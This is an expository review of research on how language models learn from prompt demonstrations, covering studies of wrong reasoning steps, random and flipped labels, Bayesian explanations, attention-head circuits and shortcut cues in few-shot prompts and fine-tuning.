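In chain-of-thought prompting, demonstrations also include the steps that lead to their answers. *Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) tested whether those steps have to be right. The researchers put false statements such as "5 + 3 = 7" into the worked examples and measured how many problems PaLM, a 62-billion-parameter Google model, then solved.

| Task | No steps | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
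|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 10.1% | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Dates | 31.6% | 45.2% | 44.8% |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0% | 60.6% | 64.8% |
| Sports | 71.1% | 93.7% | 46.0% |

Wrong arithmetic did little harm, presumably because the model could already add. The sports task asks whether a sentence is plausible, such as one saying that the basketball player Jamal Murray "was perfect from the line". The correct steps name the player's sport and the action's sport, and the answer is yes if they match. Wrong steps might assign the action to soccer, which breaks the link between the reasoning and the answer. With wrong steps, PaLM scored slightly below chance, which the researchers take as a hint that it was actively producing wrong answers. So the content of the examples can matter a great deal if it contains the rule that produces the answer.

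In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) made larger changes to the examples but left the final answers correct. In one problem, two sisters start with 32 and 42 chocolates and eat 35 in total. The altered solution subtracts 32 from 42 instead of adding them, introduces an unexplained number and still reaches the correct answer of 39 left. With such examples, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions solved 39.5% of a set of maths problems, compared with 48.5% when the steps were valid and 15.4% when the examples had no steps. When it got a problem right, its own reasoning was nearly always valid.

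Wang and colleagues describe this as 80 to 90% of the usual performance. But the model solved 15.4% of the maths problems without any steps, so the invalid steps preserved 73% of the gain from valid ones. Steps unrelated to the question reduced the score to 11.0%. In both studies, the examples seem to show the model what kind of solution to write, and it then relies on abilities it already has.

### What "labels barely matter" can mean

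The claim holds for average scores across the models and tasks that Min and colleagues tested. Once a prompt shows the kind of input, the possible labels and the format, correct pairings add little on average. Someone with unlabelled texts can therefore pair them with random labels and often get better results than with no examples. But this may not work on a new task, since GPT-J scored 22 points lower on the film reviews with randomly labelled examples than with none.

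The claim is weaker as a description of how models work. Random labels contain no rule, so the best a model can do is ignore them and use whatever else identifies the task. A model that could learn any mapping from 16 examples but treated inconsistent examples as noise would score the same as a model that never used the pairings of inputs and labels. Yoo and colleagues note that this robustness is useful when some labels are wrong by accident. To tell the two models apart, researchers need labels that consistently follow a different rule, such as flipped labels.

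Min and colleagues say that whether a model learns from its prompt depends on the definition of learning. They conclude that their models did learn in the sense of adapting to the inputs, labels and format, but didn't learn new tasks by picking up the mapping from inputs to labels in the examples. The conclusion about new tasks goes further than their evidence, because their datasets covered familiar tasks such as sentiment and entailment. A model may have learned the mapping for these tasks before seeing the prompt, so the experiments couldn't show what it would do if the demonstrations were its only source.

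## Recognising a known task and learning a new mapping

Random labels can leave accuracy intact if the model needs the demonstrations only to identify a task it already knows. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) expressed this idea mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*.

In their account, every pretraining document has a hidden concept that determines how its text continues. In short biographies, for example, a name usually leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a language model has to infer the concept from the text so far. It can do the same with a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", although hardly any ordinary document has that layout. The prediction averages over all concepts, weighting each by its probability given the prompt:

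$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

By Bayes' rule, a concept's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the prompt under that concept. For a wrong concept θ, Xie and colleagues write the ratio of the prompt's probability under θ to its probability under the right concept as $e^{n\,r_n(\theta)}$, where n is the number of demonstrations and $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. If $r_n(\theta)$ converges to a negative value for every wrong concept, the wrong concepts' weights shrink exponentially as n grows, and only the right concept remains. Xie and colleagues prove this happens if the demonstrations distinguish the concepts strongly enough to outweigh the prompt's unusual layout.

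They also prove that longer demonstrations reduce errors even when the examples aren't enough to identify one concept, because the inputs carry information about the concept too. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that models usually did worse when the example inputs came from unrelated text.

The proofs assume that the model has learned its pretraining distribution perfectly, that a simple kind of random process generates the documents, and that the right concept is among those in pretraining. Because of the last assumption, the theory can explain how a model finds a task it already knows, but not how it could learn a new one.

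### How many flipped labels should it take?

A small calculation shows what the account predicts. Suppose pretraining has left a model with odds of 99 to 1 that film reviews come with their ordinary sentiment labels and not with flipped ones. Suppose also that each of these two tasks produces its own label 90% of the time and the other label 10% of the time. Each ordinary label in the prompt then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each flipped label divides them by 9. After a ordinary labels and b flipped ones, the odds in favour of the ordinary task are

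$$99 \times 9^{\,a-b}$$

The last column of the table gives the probability that the model labels a new positive review "positive", averaged over the two tasks.

| Demonstrations | Odds, ordinary to flipped | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 8 ordinary, 8 flipped | 99 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 1 flipped | 11 to 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 flipped | 1.2 to 1 | 0.54 |
| 3 flipped | 1 to 7.4 | 0.20 |

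Evenly mixed labels cancel out, so the model answers as it did before, but three consistently flipped labels are enough to overturn odds of 99 to 1.

Many real models stick to the ordinary task far more than the calculation predicts. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, gave models 32 flipped examples for two-way tasks, and the smaller ones mostly kept giving the ordinary labels. For the calculation to still favour the ordinary task after 32 flipped labels, the prior odds would have to exceed 9³², about 3 × 10³⁰ to 1. Alternatively, each example would have to change the odds by a factor of less than 1.16 instead of 9, or the flipped task would have to be missing from the model's set of concepts. The Bayesian account is compatible with any of these, so accuracy alone is a weak test of it.

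### Confidence can fall while accuracy doesn't

The calculation left out a third possibility, that the labels are random. Suppose this starts with the same small weight as the flipped task, so the odds of ordinary, flipped and random labels are 99 to 1 to 1. If labels are random, a pair of one ordinary and one flipped label, in a given order, has a probability of 0.25. Under either sentiment task, it has a probability of 0.09. Eight such pairs therefore favour random labels over either task by a factor of (0.25/0.09)⁸, or about 3,500. The probability of "positive" for a positive review drops from 89% to 51%, but "positive" is still the more probable label, so a researcher who records only the model's top answer sees no change.

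Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, looked at these probabilities in models from the LLaMa and Falcon families. With random labels, LLaMa-2-70B gave the correct label a lower average log-probability on all nine of their tasks. On film reviews it was 0.51 nats lower, which cuts a typical probability by about 40%. Only the 40-billion-parameter Falcon model lost much accuracy on this task, although the probabilities got worse for all the Falcon models. The LLaMa models lost accuracy more often.

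Kossen and colleagues therefore reject the claim that models ignore the pairings. They suggest that Min and colleagues missed much of the effect because they measured only the models' answers, always used 16 demonstrations, tested only one model above 20 billion parameters, and included tasks on which the models did little better than guessing.

They also tested a task that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Two of the researchers supplied private messages they had sent each other, and the model had to identify who wrote each one. All but one of the models did better than chance, and within the LLaMa-2 family the larger models did best. A model may have learned in pretraining what identifying an author generally involves, but it could learn which style belonged to which person only from the demonstrations. Min and colleagues' experiments lacked this evidence because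 all their tasks were familiar.

### Objections to the Bayesian account

Kossen and colleagues also found two ways in which models differ from the learner in the calculation. After enough flipped labels, that learner should be as confident in the flipped task as it would otherwise be in the ordinary one. The models learned flipped labels well enough to beat chance, but their confidence levelled off below what they reached with ordinary labels, even with the longest prompts they could take. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but made no difference once there were many examples.

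The order of the examples should not matter in the calculation either, since the odds depend only on how many labels of each kind there are. Kossen and colleagues gave models N ordinary examples followed by N flipped ones, N flipped followed by N ordinary, or the two kinds in alternation. The predictions differed across the three arrangements, and the most recent examples had the most influence.

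Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a more general requirement. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a biased coin and has to predict the next one. If it first generates some further tosses itself and adds them to the prompt, its prediction may change in any single run, but averaged over many runs it should stay the same, because made-up tosses contain no new information about the coin. Formally, for every k,

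$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_1, \ldots, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_1, \ldots, Z_n)$$

This is called the martingale property, and any Bayesian learner that treats the order of the data as irrelevant must have it. When models continued the sequence for 25 tosses, most passed, with GPT-4 as the main exception. With 100 tosses, they violated the property more often. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test with made-up patients who did or didn't have a symptom and a disease.

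Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their results are convincing evidence against exact Bayesian inference on data whose order is irrelevant. But the data were artificial, and small errors build up when a model generates a long sequence. The tests don't rule out that models weigh evidence for different tasks in a roughly Bayesian way. Sensitivity to order doesn't refute the original theory either. Xie and colleagues trained small models on synthetic documents that matched their assumptions, and these models were also sensitive to the order of the examples. Their theory treats the prompt as one continuous text in which each example affects the next, whereas the calculation above treats the examples as independent.

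### Separating recognition from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave names to the two things a model might be doing. Task recognition means identifying a known task from the inputs and labels and then applying what pretraining taught the model about it. The pairings make no difference, so a model that only recognises tasks satisfies

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

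Task learning means acquiring a mapping from the pairs themselves.

Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets to measure each ability. With random labels, a model can rely only on recognising the task. When the labels are unrelated symbols, such as numbers or letters, and the prompt doesn't describe the task, the model has to learn the mapping. Gold labels allow it to do both. Because models tend to associate "0" with negative, the researchers reassigned the symbols at random for every prompt.

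With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above guessing after 8 examples. With unrelated labels, extra examples helped small models little, while large models improved steeply. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with unrelated labels as with gold ones. Larger models also did better with gold labels, so the gap between gold and random labels grew with model size. Min and colleagues' result therefore best describes smaller models, since most of the models they tested had at most 13 billion parameters.

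Unrelated labels helped large models less on NLI than on sentiment, which is a reason to ask what these models are learning. If the prompt uses "0" for bad reviews and "1" for good ones, the model has to learn which symbol goes with which sentiment, but it can already distinguish good reviews from bad ones. Pan and colleagues accept that task learning may be an advanced form of task recognition, in which the model matches the pattern in the demonstrations to concepts from pretraining.

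### Flipped labels and model size

Lu and colleagues tested models with unrelated labels, which the prior does not help predict, and with flipped labels, which contradict the prior. In the flipped-label test, they flipped between 0 and 100% of the prompt labels in six two-way classification tasks, but scored the answers against the ordinary labels. The accuracy of a model that follows fully flipped demonstrations should therefore fall below 50%, and the better the model is at the task, the further its accuracy should fall.

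When the labels in the demonstrations were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all its original answers would have given 9.7%, so it followed the demonstrations most of the time but not always. The GPT-3 models never fell significantly below chance. In these models, the flipped examples cancelled the prior but did not replace it with the new mapping. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) fell as low as 31%.

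Lu and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale. The PaLM models are the best evidence for this because they have the same training data and differ only in size. GPT-3 fits the conclusion less well. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters, but they class it as "small" because it behaves like the small models, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim for both small and large models. In their tests, smaller models also moved towards the flipped labels, and larger ones never followed them as confidently as ordinary labels.

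The results with unrelated labels were similar. Replacing the label words with "foo" and "bar" hurt small models much more than large ones. On RTE, PaLM scored around chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above chance at 540 billion.

Instruction tuning made the PaLM models better at learning a new mapping when the labels had no relevant meaning, but less able to go against a meaning the labels already had. With unrelated labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, scored 9.6 points higher than the original model of the same size and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. This pattern can't be true of every kind of instruction tuning, because text-davinci-002, which followed flipped labels so well, was also tuned to follow instructions.

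Following flipped labels isn't always desirable. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeats the test with 16 examples and reports that flipped labels affect larger models more, both with and without instruction tuning. It treats the flipped labels as noise, which affects a model least when the model relies on its prior.

### Training models to use the pairings

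A likely reason Flan-PaLM has trouble learning a new mapping is that its training rarely required it to use the pairings of inputs and labels. A typical prompt contained an instruction and meaningful label words, and either could be enough to identify the task. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) removed both by fine-tuning Flan-PaLM models on 22 datasets with no instructions and with labels drawn from about 30,000 arbitrary symbols. To find the right answer, the models had to work out from the examples what the symbols meant.

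The 62-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 50.5% to 60.3% on 11 new tasks with neither instructions nor meaningful labels, where guessing gives 42.4%. The training data contained only language tasks, but the models also got better at working out rules for changing lists of numbers, such as removing the last element. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved on these list tasks by 18.2 points but got worse at ordinary prompts, dropping from 63.9% to 57.6% when it had both an instruction and meaningful labels. The larger models improved slightly on ordinary prompts.

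Symbol tuning removed much of the models' resistance to flipped labels, although the training included no flipped labels. Accuracy at following them rose by 26.5, 33.7 and 34.0 points for the models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. But the models had started far below chance, and afterwards their average accuracy was not significantly above it. They clearly followed the flipped labels on only some datasets.

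These results fit Min and colleagues' guess that MetaICL's training had taught it to rely on easier cues than the pairings.

Fine-tuning on the flipped task is a more direct solution. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested this on the task of determining whether a list of steps leads back to the starting point, with the answers "yes" and "no" swapped. Prompting alone did very badly. Fine-tuning did much better, especially when the training prompts also contained demonstrations.

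Much longer prompts can teach a model a new mapping without any training. With enough demonstrations, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to its usual performance on financial sentiment even though the label words had swapped meanings. The plateau Kossen and colleagues observed may therefore reflect their models and prompt lengths more than a permanent limit, although they measured confidence as well as accuracy.

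*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) used the same kind of financial test and found that a model needed substantially more examples to flip its labels than to take on a persona. The researchers also pushed the model's internal activations towards or away from the flipped labels. Their mathematical model of belief change predicted the probability of the flipped label for different numbers of examples and strengths of push, with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data. This gives some support to the view that demonstrations gradually build up evidence against a prior, even if the inference isn't exactly Bayesian.

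### A measure that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025) argues in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* that small models cannot override what label words mean. The study covers eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and eight classification tasks. Its main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero across thousands of predictions.

The rate could not have been anything else. It counts how often a prediction ŷ equals both the true label y* and the label that the flipped demonstrations call for, φ(y*):

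$$P\big(\hat{y} = y^* \;\text{and}\; \hat{y} = \varphi(y^*)\big)$$

Flipping changes every label, so φ(y*) never equals y* and no answer can match both. A model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would also get zero.

In the study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled film reviews from the SST-2 dataset with 92.5% accuracy after eight ordinary demonstrations and 47.4% after eight flipped ones. On IMDB, another set of film reviews, the figures were 93.7% and 48.4%. After flipped demonstrations, the model therefore gave the flipped label about half the time. Eight flipped examples were enough to disrupt its usual labelling but not to teach it the reverse mapping. Lu and colleagues' experiment found much the same with GPT-3.

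The claim that small models "cannot" flip their labels is too strong. One flipped example lowered Llama's sentiment accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so accuracy still depended on the number of examples, and the study tested no more than eight. The prompt also began with an ordinary instruction to classify the review as POS or NEG, which favoured the usual meanings of those labels.

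On news topics, which have four labels, the results look more like confusion than a choice between two rules. After eight flipped examples, Llama gave the true label 43.9% of the time, the demonstrated one 20.8%, and neither in the remaining third. Mistral had responded similarly when Mishra and colleagues moved the definitions in its codebook to other labels.

### Attention heads for recognition and for learning

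If recognition and learning are different processes, different parts of the model might carry them out. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for these parts among the attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Each head adds a vector to the model's internal state, and the state after the last layer determines the probability of each possible next word.

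Yang and colleagues scored each attention head in two ways. The recognition score measures how much of a head's output lies in the directions that make any of the task's labels more probable. The learning score measures how much of that part favours the correct label over the others. They removed the top 3% of heads on each score and tested Llama3-8B on seven datasets with eight demonstrations per prompt.

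Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, accuracy dropped by about 30%, but the share of valid labels fell by only about 10%. The model still usually answered with a valid label, but more often chose the wrong one.

Changes to the prompt gave consistent results. When the researchers scrambled the letters in the example texts, there was no mapping left to learn, and removing the learning heads made almost no further difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, removing the heads that had supported the original label words mattered much less. In the opposite test, they added the recognition heads' outputs from prompts with demonstrations to the model's state on prompts without any, which restored accuracy to about the few-shot level. On a film-review writing task, which has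 no fixed set of labels, adding the learning heads' outputs helped more.

These experiments separate choosing a valid label from choosing the correct one, which isn't quite the distinction Pan and colleagues drew. In their sense, recognising a sentiment task includes applying what the model learned about sentiment in pretraining. The "learning" heads attend mostly to the new input and little to the demonstrations' labels, so they may be using that pretrained knowledge to classify the input. If so, removing them would lower accuracy even if the model had learned nothing from how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels.

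### A circuit for arbitrary labels

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that do require learning. Each contained up to 12 short sentences with labels such as "foo" and "bar", followed by a new sentence to label. They traced the computation in three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

Suppose "foo" follows a sentence about a pleasant evening and "bar" follows one about a bad meal. In the middle layers, attention heads that Gao and Gao call writers copy the class of each sentence, such as pleasant or unpleasant, to the position of the label after it. That position then holds both the class and the label. When the model reaches the new sentence, heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare its class with the stored ones and copy the labels stored with the matching classes. This is a lookup,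 with no step resembling the weight updates of training.

The main evidence comes from pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. The researchers ran the model on one prompt and replaced some of its internal activations with those from the other prompt. They then measured the change in the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label.

- To find where the model stores the labels, they exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout. In Qwen, most of the effect (86%) came through what the upper-layer heads copy from the label positions, known as the values.
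- To find where it stores the classes, they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class and kept its label. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. Most of that change (2.35 nats) came through what the heads match against at the label positions, known as the keys.
- As a control, they replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length. The margin moved by only 0.08 nats.

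Removing 20 readers from Qwen lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, though no single reader was essential. Removing 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by only 0.02 nats.

The lookup also depends on a signal at the end of the prompt that indicates whether any label has occurred more than once. Without this signal, the readers attend mostly to the start of the prompt and copy nothing useful. With one example per class, the model gave the right label only about 20% of the time, compared with 96% with six per class. In the larger Qwen3-8B, adding the signal to prompts without repeated labels raised the margin by 1.11 nats, and removing it from prompts with repeated labels lowered the margin by 1.07. Random changes of the same size had little effect.

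Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they identified were sufficient. They kept 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads, along with some of its later feed-forward layers, and at the final position replaced the output of each remaining head with its output on a different prompt. With arbitrary labels, the margin was at least as large as in the complete model, whereas a random set of the same size did much worse. Because the rest of the prompt was processed normally, this shows that the heads can read the stored pairs but not that they can write them.

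The models never learned some rules, such as labelling words by their third letter, however many examples the prompt contained. For the third-letter rule, the researchers found no simple representation of the property at the point where the model answers. When they wrote the missing class information into the label positions by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. The circuit can only attach new labels to distinctions the model already represents. This supports Pan and colleagues' suspicion that much task learning is close to recognition. Fine-tuning is similar in that it readily picks up features that are easy to extract from the model's representations and struggles with the rest.

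### Word meaning against demonstrations

The same study contains a recent flipped-label test. Gao and Gao gave each prompt once with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and once with the two exchanged. In both cases they counted the label that the demonstrations called for as correct. If N is the margin with natural labels and F the margin with flipped ones, then

$$R = \frac{N + F}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{N - F}{2}$$

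R is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, and P is the part that follows the meaning of the words. The margin is R + P with natural labels and R − P with flipped labels, where the two parts oppose each other. The table gives both parts in nats for Qwen3 models with 12 demonstrations.

| Model | Demonstrations (R) | Word meaning (P) | Flipped-label margin (R − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
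| 0.6B base | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7B base | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4B base | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8B base | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |
| 4B instruct | 7.30 | 6.75 | 0.55 |

Larger models had stronger priors, but the effect of the demonstrations grew faster with size. This reproduces the trend that Lu and colleagues reported, without a sudden change at any one size. Even the smallest model responded to the demonstrations, since flipping the labels reduced its margin from 2.18 to about zero. This agrees with Kossen and colleagues' view that small models use flipped labels, but not enough to overcome the prior.

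Any two margins can be split into R and P, so the split alone doesn't prove that the model has two separate processes. The interventions are better evidence. The part that follows word meaning mostly lay outside the circuit, and removing feed-forward layers that the circuit doesn't use caused a drop of 3.8 nats with meaningful labels but only 1.1 with arbitrary ones. Another group of heads suppressed the influence of word meaning, and their combined effect grew with model size, from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest, although this is a correlation across only four models.

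Instruction tuning made the 4-billion-parameter model far more confident in both directions but barely changed the balance, with the ratio of P to R rising from 88% to 92%. Flan-PaLM had changed more, so the effect of instruction tuning on flipped labels seems to depend on how developers do it.

The closest evidence for a larger instruction-tuned model comes from Mishra and colleagues' label-swapping test. Llama-3.3-70B switched most of the affected answers when the prompt had no codebook, so it evidently can go against a label's ordinary meaning. But the demonstrations were the texts the researchers found most similar to the one being labelled, so the model could often copy a label from them, which is easier than applying a reversed rule to an unfamiliar text. All of these models are also well behind the current frontier, and the trend with size in the Qwen3 family stops at 8 billion parameters.

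## Misleading cues inside a few examples

Demonstrations can mislead a model even when all their labels are correct. If every positive review in a prompt is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant, sentiment and topic fit the labels equally well. A small sample eliminates fewer possible rules, so the model's existing biases matter more, although Brown and colleagues expected in-context learning to be less affected by misleading cues.

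### Fine-tuning on 48 examples

Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, used prompt-based fine-tuning to train RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) on 16 MNLI examples per label, 48 in all, and tested it on HANS. It scored 98.7% on the pairs where the overlap rules give the right answer and 7.4% on the conflict items, where guessing would score 50%. For example, it judged that "The lawyers helped the judge" entails "The judge helped the lawyers". BERT had failed about as badly after training on all of MNLI's roughly 393,000 examples.

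The model is very unlikely to have learned the full overlap rule from its 48 examples. McCoy and colleagues counted only 2,158 examples in MNLI that support that rule, so a sample of 48 contains 0.26 of them on average. The model must have either generalised from partial overlap or strengthened a tendency it already had.

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, compared the same model before and after training, using MNLI, SNLI and QQP, a set of question pairs, some of which are duplicates. Each dataset has a challenge set with many pairs that share words but differ in meaning. Each cell below gives the ordinary test score followed by the challenge set score, as F1 for QQP and accuracy for the others.

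| Training data and challenge set | No training | 512 examples per label | 512 per label, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, HANS | 51.1 / 62.6 | 84.3 / 54.8 | 82.7 / 60.2 |
| SNLI, Scramble Test | 49.7 / 64.7 | 88.1 / 50.1 | 87.6 / 55.4 |
| QQP, PAWS | 35.4 / 51.8 | 82.1 / 29.6 | 81.5 / 37.1 |

Training raised every score on the ordinary tests but lowered every score on the challenge tests. On the word-overlap part of HANS, accuracy fell below 10% on items where the cue points to the wrong answer. The model had relied less on the cue before training, and training on data with almost no counterexamples increased that reliance. Changing the number of passes through the data made little difference, so Utama and colleagues attribute the drop more to the number of examples than to the number of updates.

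Their remedy penalises weights for moving away from their pretrained values:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual training loss, $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^*$ is its pretrained value, and α and λ set the strength of the penalty. The penalty recovered 5 to 8 points on the challenge sets and lowered scores on the ordinary tests by less than 2 points. On PAWS and the Scramble Test, it recovered only about a third of the points lost during training.

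The two studies differ on how quickly the damage happens. Utama and colleagues describe a gradual decline up to 512 examples per label, but Kavumba and colleagues' model averaged only 53% on HANS after 16. Both groups used RoBERTa-large and closely followed the method of Gao and colleagues.

A model needs more data to learn some cues. Kavumba and colleagues also tested a model on COPA, which involves choosing the more plausible of two causes or effects. Some cues in COPA lie in the answer choices alone, such as words that are more common in correct answers. With up to 32 training examples, the model did about equally well with and without these cues. With 100 examples, it scored 84.6% with them and 80.0% without.

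Other cues connect the answer's words to the question. The gap between items with and without these cues was already 27 points after eight examples. Eight examples are too few to teach such associations, so they probably came from pretraining. The items without these cues may also be harder, since the researchers selected items that other models got wrong when the words of the answers were out of order.

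### Trigger words in demonstrations

In-context learning doesn't change the weights, so it can't erase what pretraining taught the model, but it can still teach a cue. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, used prompts with four correctly labelled demonstrations. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the end of every demonstration with one label. They then created conflict items by adding the same trigger to test items with the other label.

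The table shows the percentage accuracy of four OPT models on film reviews (SST-2) and product reviews (CR), calculated from the drops that Tang and colleagues report.

| Model | Films, no trigger | Word | Sentence | Products, no trigger | Word | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1 | 84.3 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 82.3 | 40.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1 | 85.3 | 58.8 | 89.3 | 85.5 | 30.7 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5 | 85.0 | 69.9 | 89.0 | 83.6 | 39.8 |
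| OPT-13B | 96.0 | 75.4 | 62.3 | 92.3 | 67.9 | 57.7 |

Four examples were enough for a model to pick up a meaningless cue, or trigger. Triggers only in the demonstrations changed accuracy by less than 7 points, and triggers only in the test items by less than 4, so most of the damage came from having the trigger in both. Triggers at the end of the text had the most effect. A writing style, such as Shakespearean English, also worked as a trigger, which could occur by accident in real data.

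For most models, the drop was largest with two demonstrations and shrank as more were added. In prompts with eight demonstrations, a trigger in one did more harm than a trigger in four. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that models are remarkably good at spotting shortcuts. But if models relied on a cue according to the evidence for it, four triggers should have done more harm than one, so a cruder mechanism may be responsible.

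### Which of two features wins

A planted sentence is an artificial cue. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, used ordinary features of existing datasets instead. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations labelled 0 or 1, and two features predicted the labels perfectly. The test items were 1,200 conflict items. For a feature h and a model f, the score is the share of test items on which the model's answer matches the feature:

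$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

The scores of the two features add up to 1, and 0.5 means no preference.

Si and colleagues tested the original GPT-3 (davinci) and an instruction-tuned version (text-davinci-002). Both models generally favoured sentiment over topic, length, final punctuation, capital letters and particular words, but neither had a clear preference in toxicity classification. They differed on natural language inference. When word overlap and entailment implied different answers, GPT-3 followed overlap on 69.5% of items and the tuned model on 39.2%. GPT-3 also sorted sentence pairs by genre, such as government reports against fiction, 88% of the time. The tuned model may have seen similar tasks during instruction tuning, which would make entailment the more natural reading.

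These results resemble the differences in feature strength found in fine-tuning, but the model doesn't always favor the "superficial" feature. In the sentiment tests, the intended feature was also the easier one for the model to use.

Si and colleagues then tried four ways to steer the models. They replaced 0 and 1 with meaningful label words, added an instruction naming the intended feature, added a stock explanation to each demonstration ("The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1"), or replaced half of the demonstrations with conflict items labelled by the intended feature. The table gives the average percentage of answers that followed the intended feature, which was either the dataset's usual task, such as entailment, or the alternative, such as length. The averages for the usual task leave out sentiment, where the models already followed the usual task without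 steering.

| Change to the prompt | Usual task, GPT-3 | Usual task, tuned | Alternative, GPT-3 | Alternative, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Meaningful label words | 51.4 | 66.2 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Instruction | 41.1 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Explanations | 53.9 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Conflict items | 52.4 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 51.6 |

Instructions had almost no effect on GPT-3 but worked well on the tuned model. Adding conflict items is the most revealing remedy, because only the intended feature then fits all 16 demonstrations. A learner that looked for a rule consistent with the data would score close to 100%, but the models averaged between 52% and 69%.

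How well a remedy worked depended on the feature. Meaningful label words raised the tuned model's use of the government-or-fiction distinction from 28.7% to 95.5%. No remedy made the model sort reliably by word overlap. Label words and instructions slightly reduced its use of overlap, and conflict items raised it only to 51.9%. Gao and Gao later found a similar limit: their circuit could attach new labels only to distinctions the model already represented.

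Less ambiguous demonstrations still help much larger models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested models with 30 and 235 billion parameters on two tasks. On both, demonstrations that point to a single rule gave higher accuracy than ones that fit several, and the advantage generally grew with the number of demonstrations. For fine-tuning on scarce data, *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) proposes turning a written statement of the intended rule into extra training objectives.

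### Six kinds of cue and step-by-step reasoning

A model can also bring a shortcut with it, so that a cue in the test item misleads it whatever the demonstrations contain. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, built a test called Shortcut Suite with six kinds of cue in NLI:

- Word overlap, unbroken stretches of the premise, and complete phrases, all taken from HANS.
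- Negation, which they added by ending the hypothesis with a statement such as "and green is not red".
- Position, which they tested by repeating phrases such as "and red is red" five times at the start or end of a sentence.
- Style, for which they rewrote the premise in biblical English.

Without demonstrations, GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary MNLI items was 85.6%. It fell to 54.3% with the added negations, 67.4% with the repeated phrases and 70.0% with biblical English. GPT-4 also predicted contradiction more often when the hypothesis contained an added negation, as a model relying on that cue would. The edited sentences are strange, though, and it could be reasonable for a model not to predict that a premise about quotations entails anything about the colour green.

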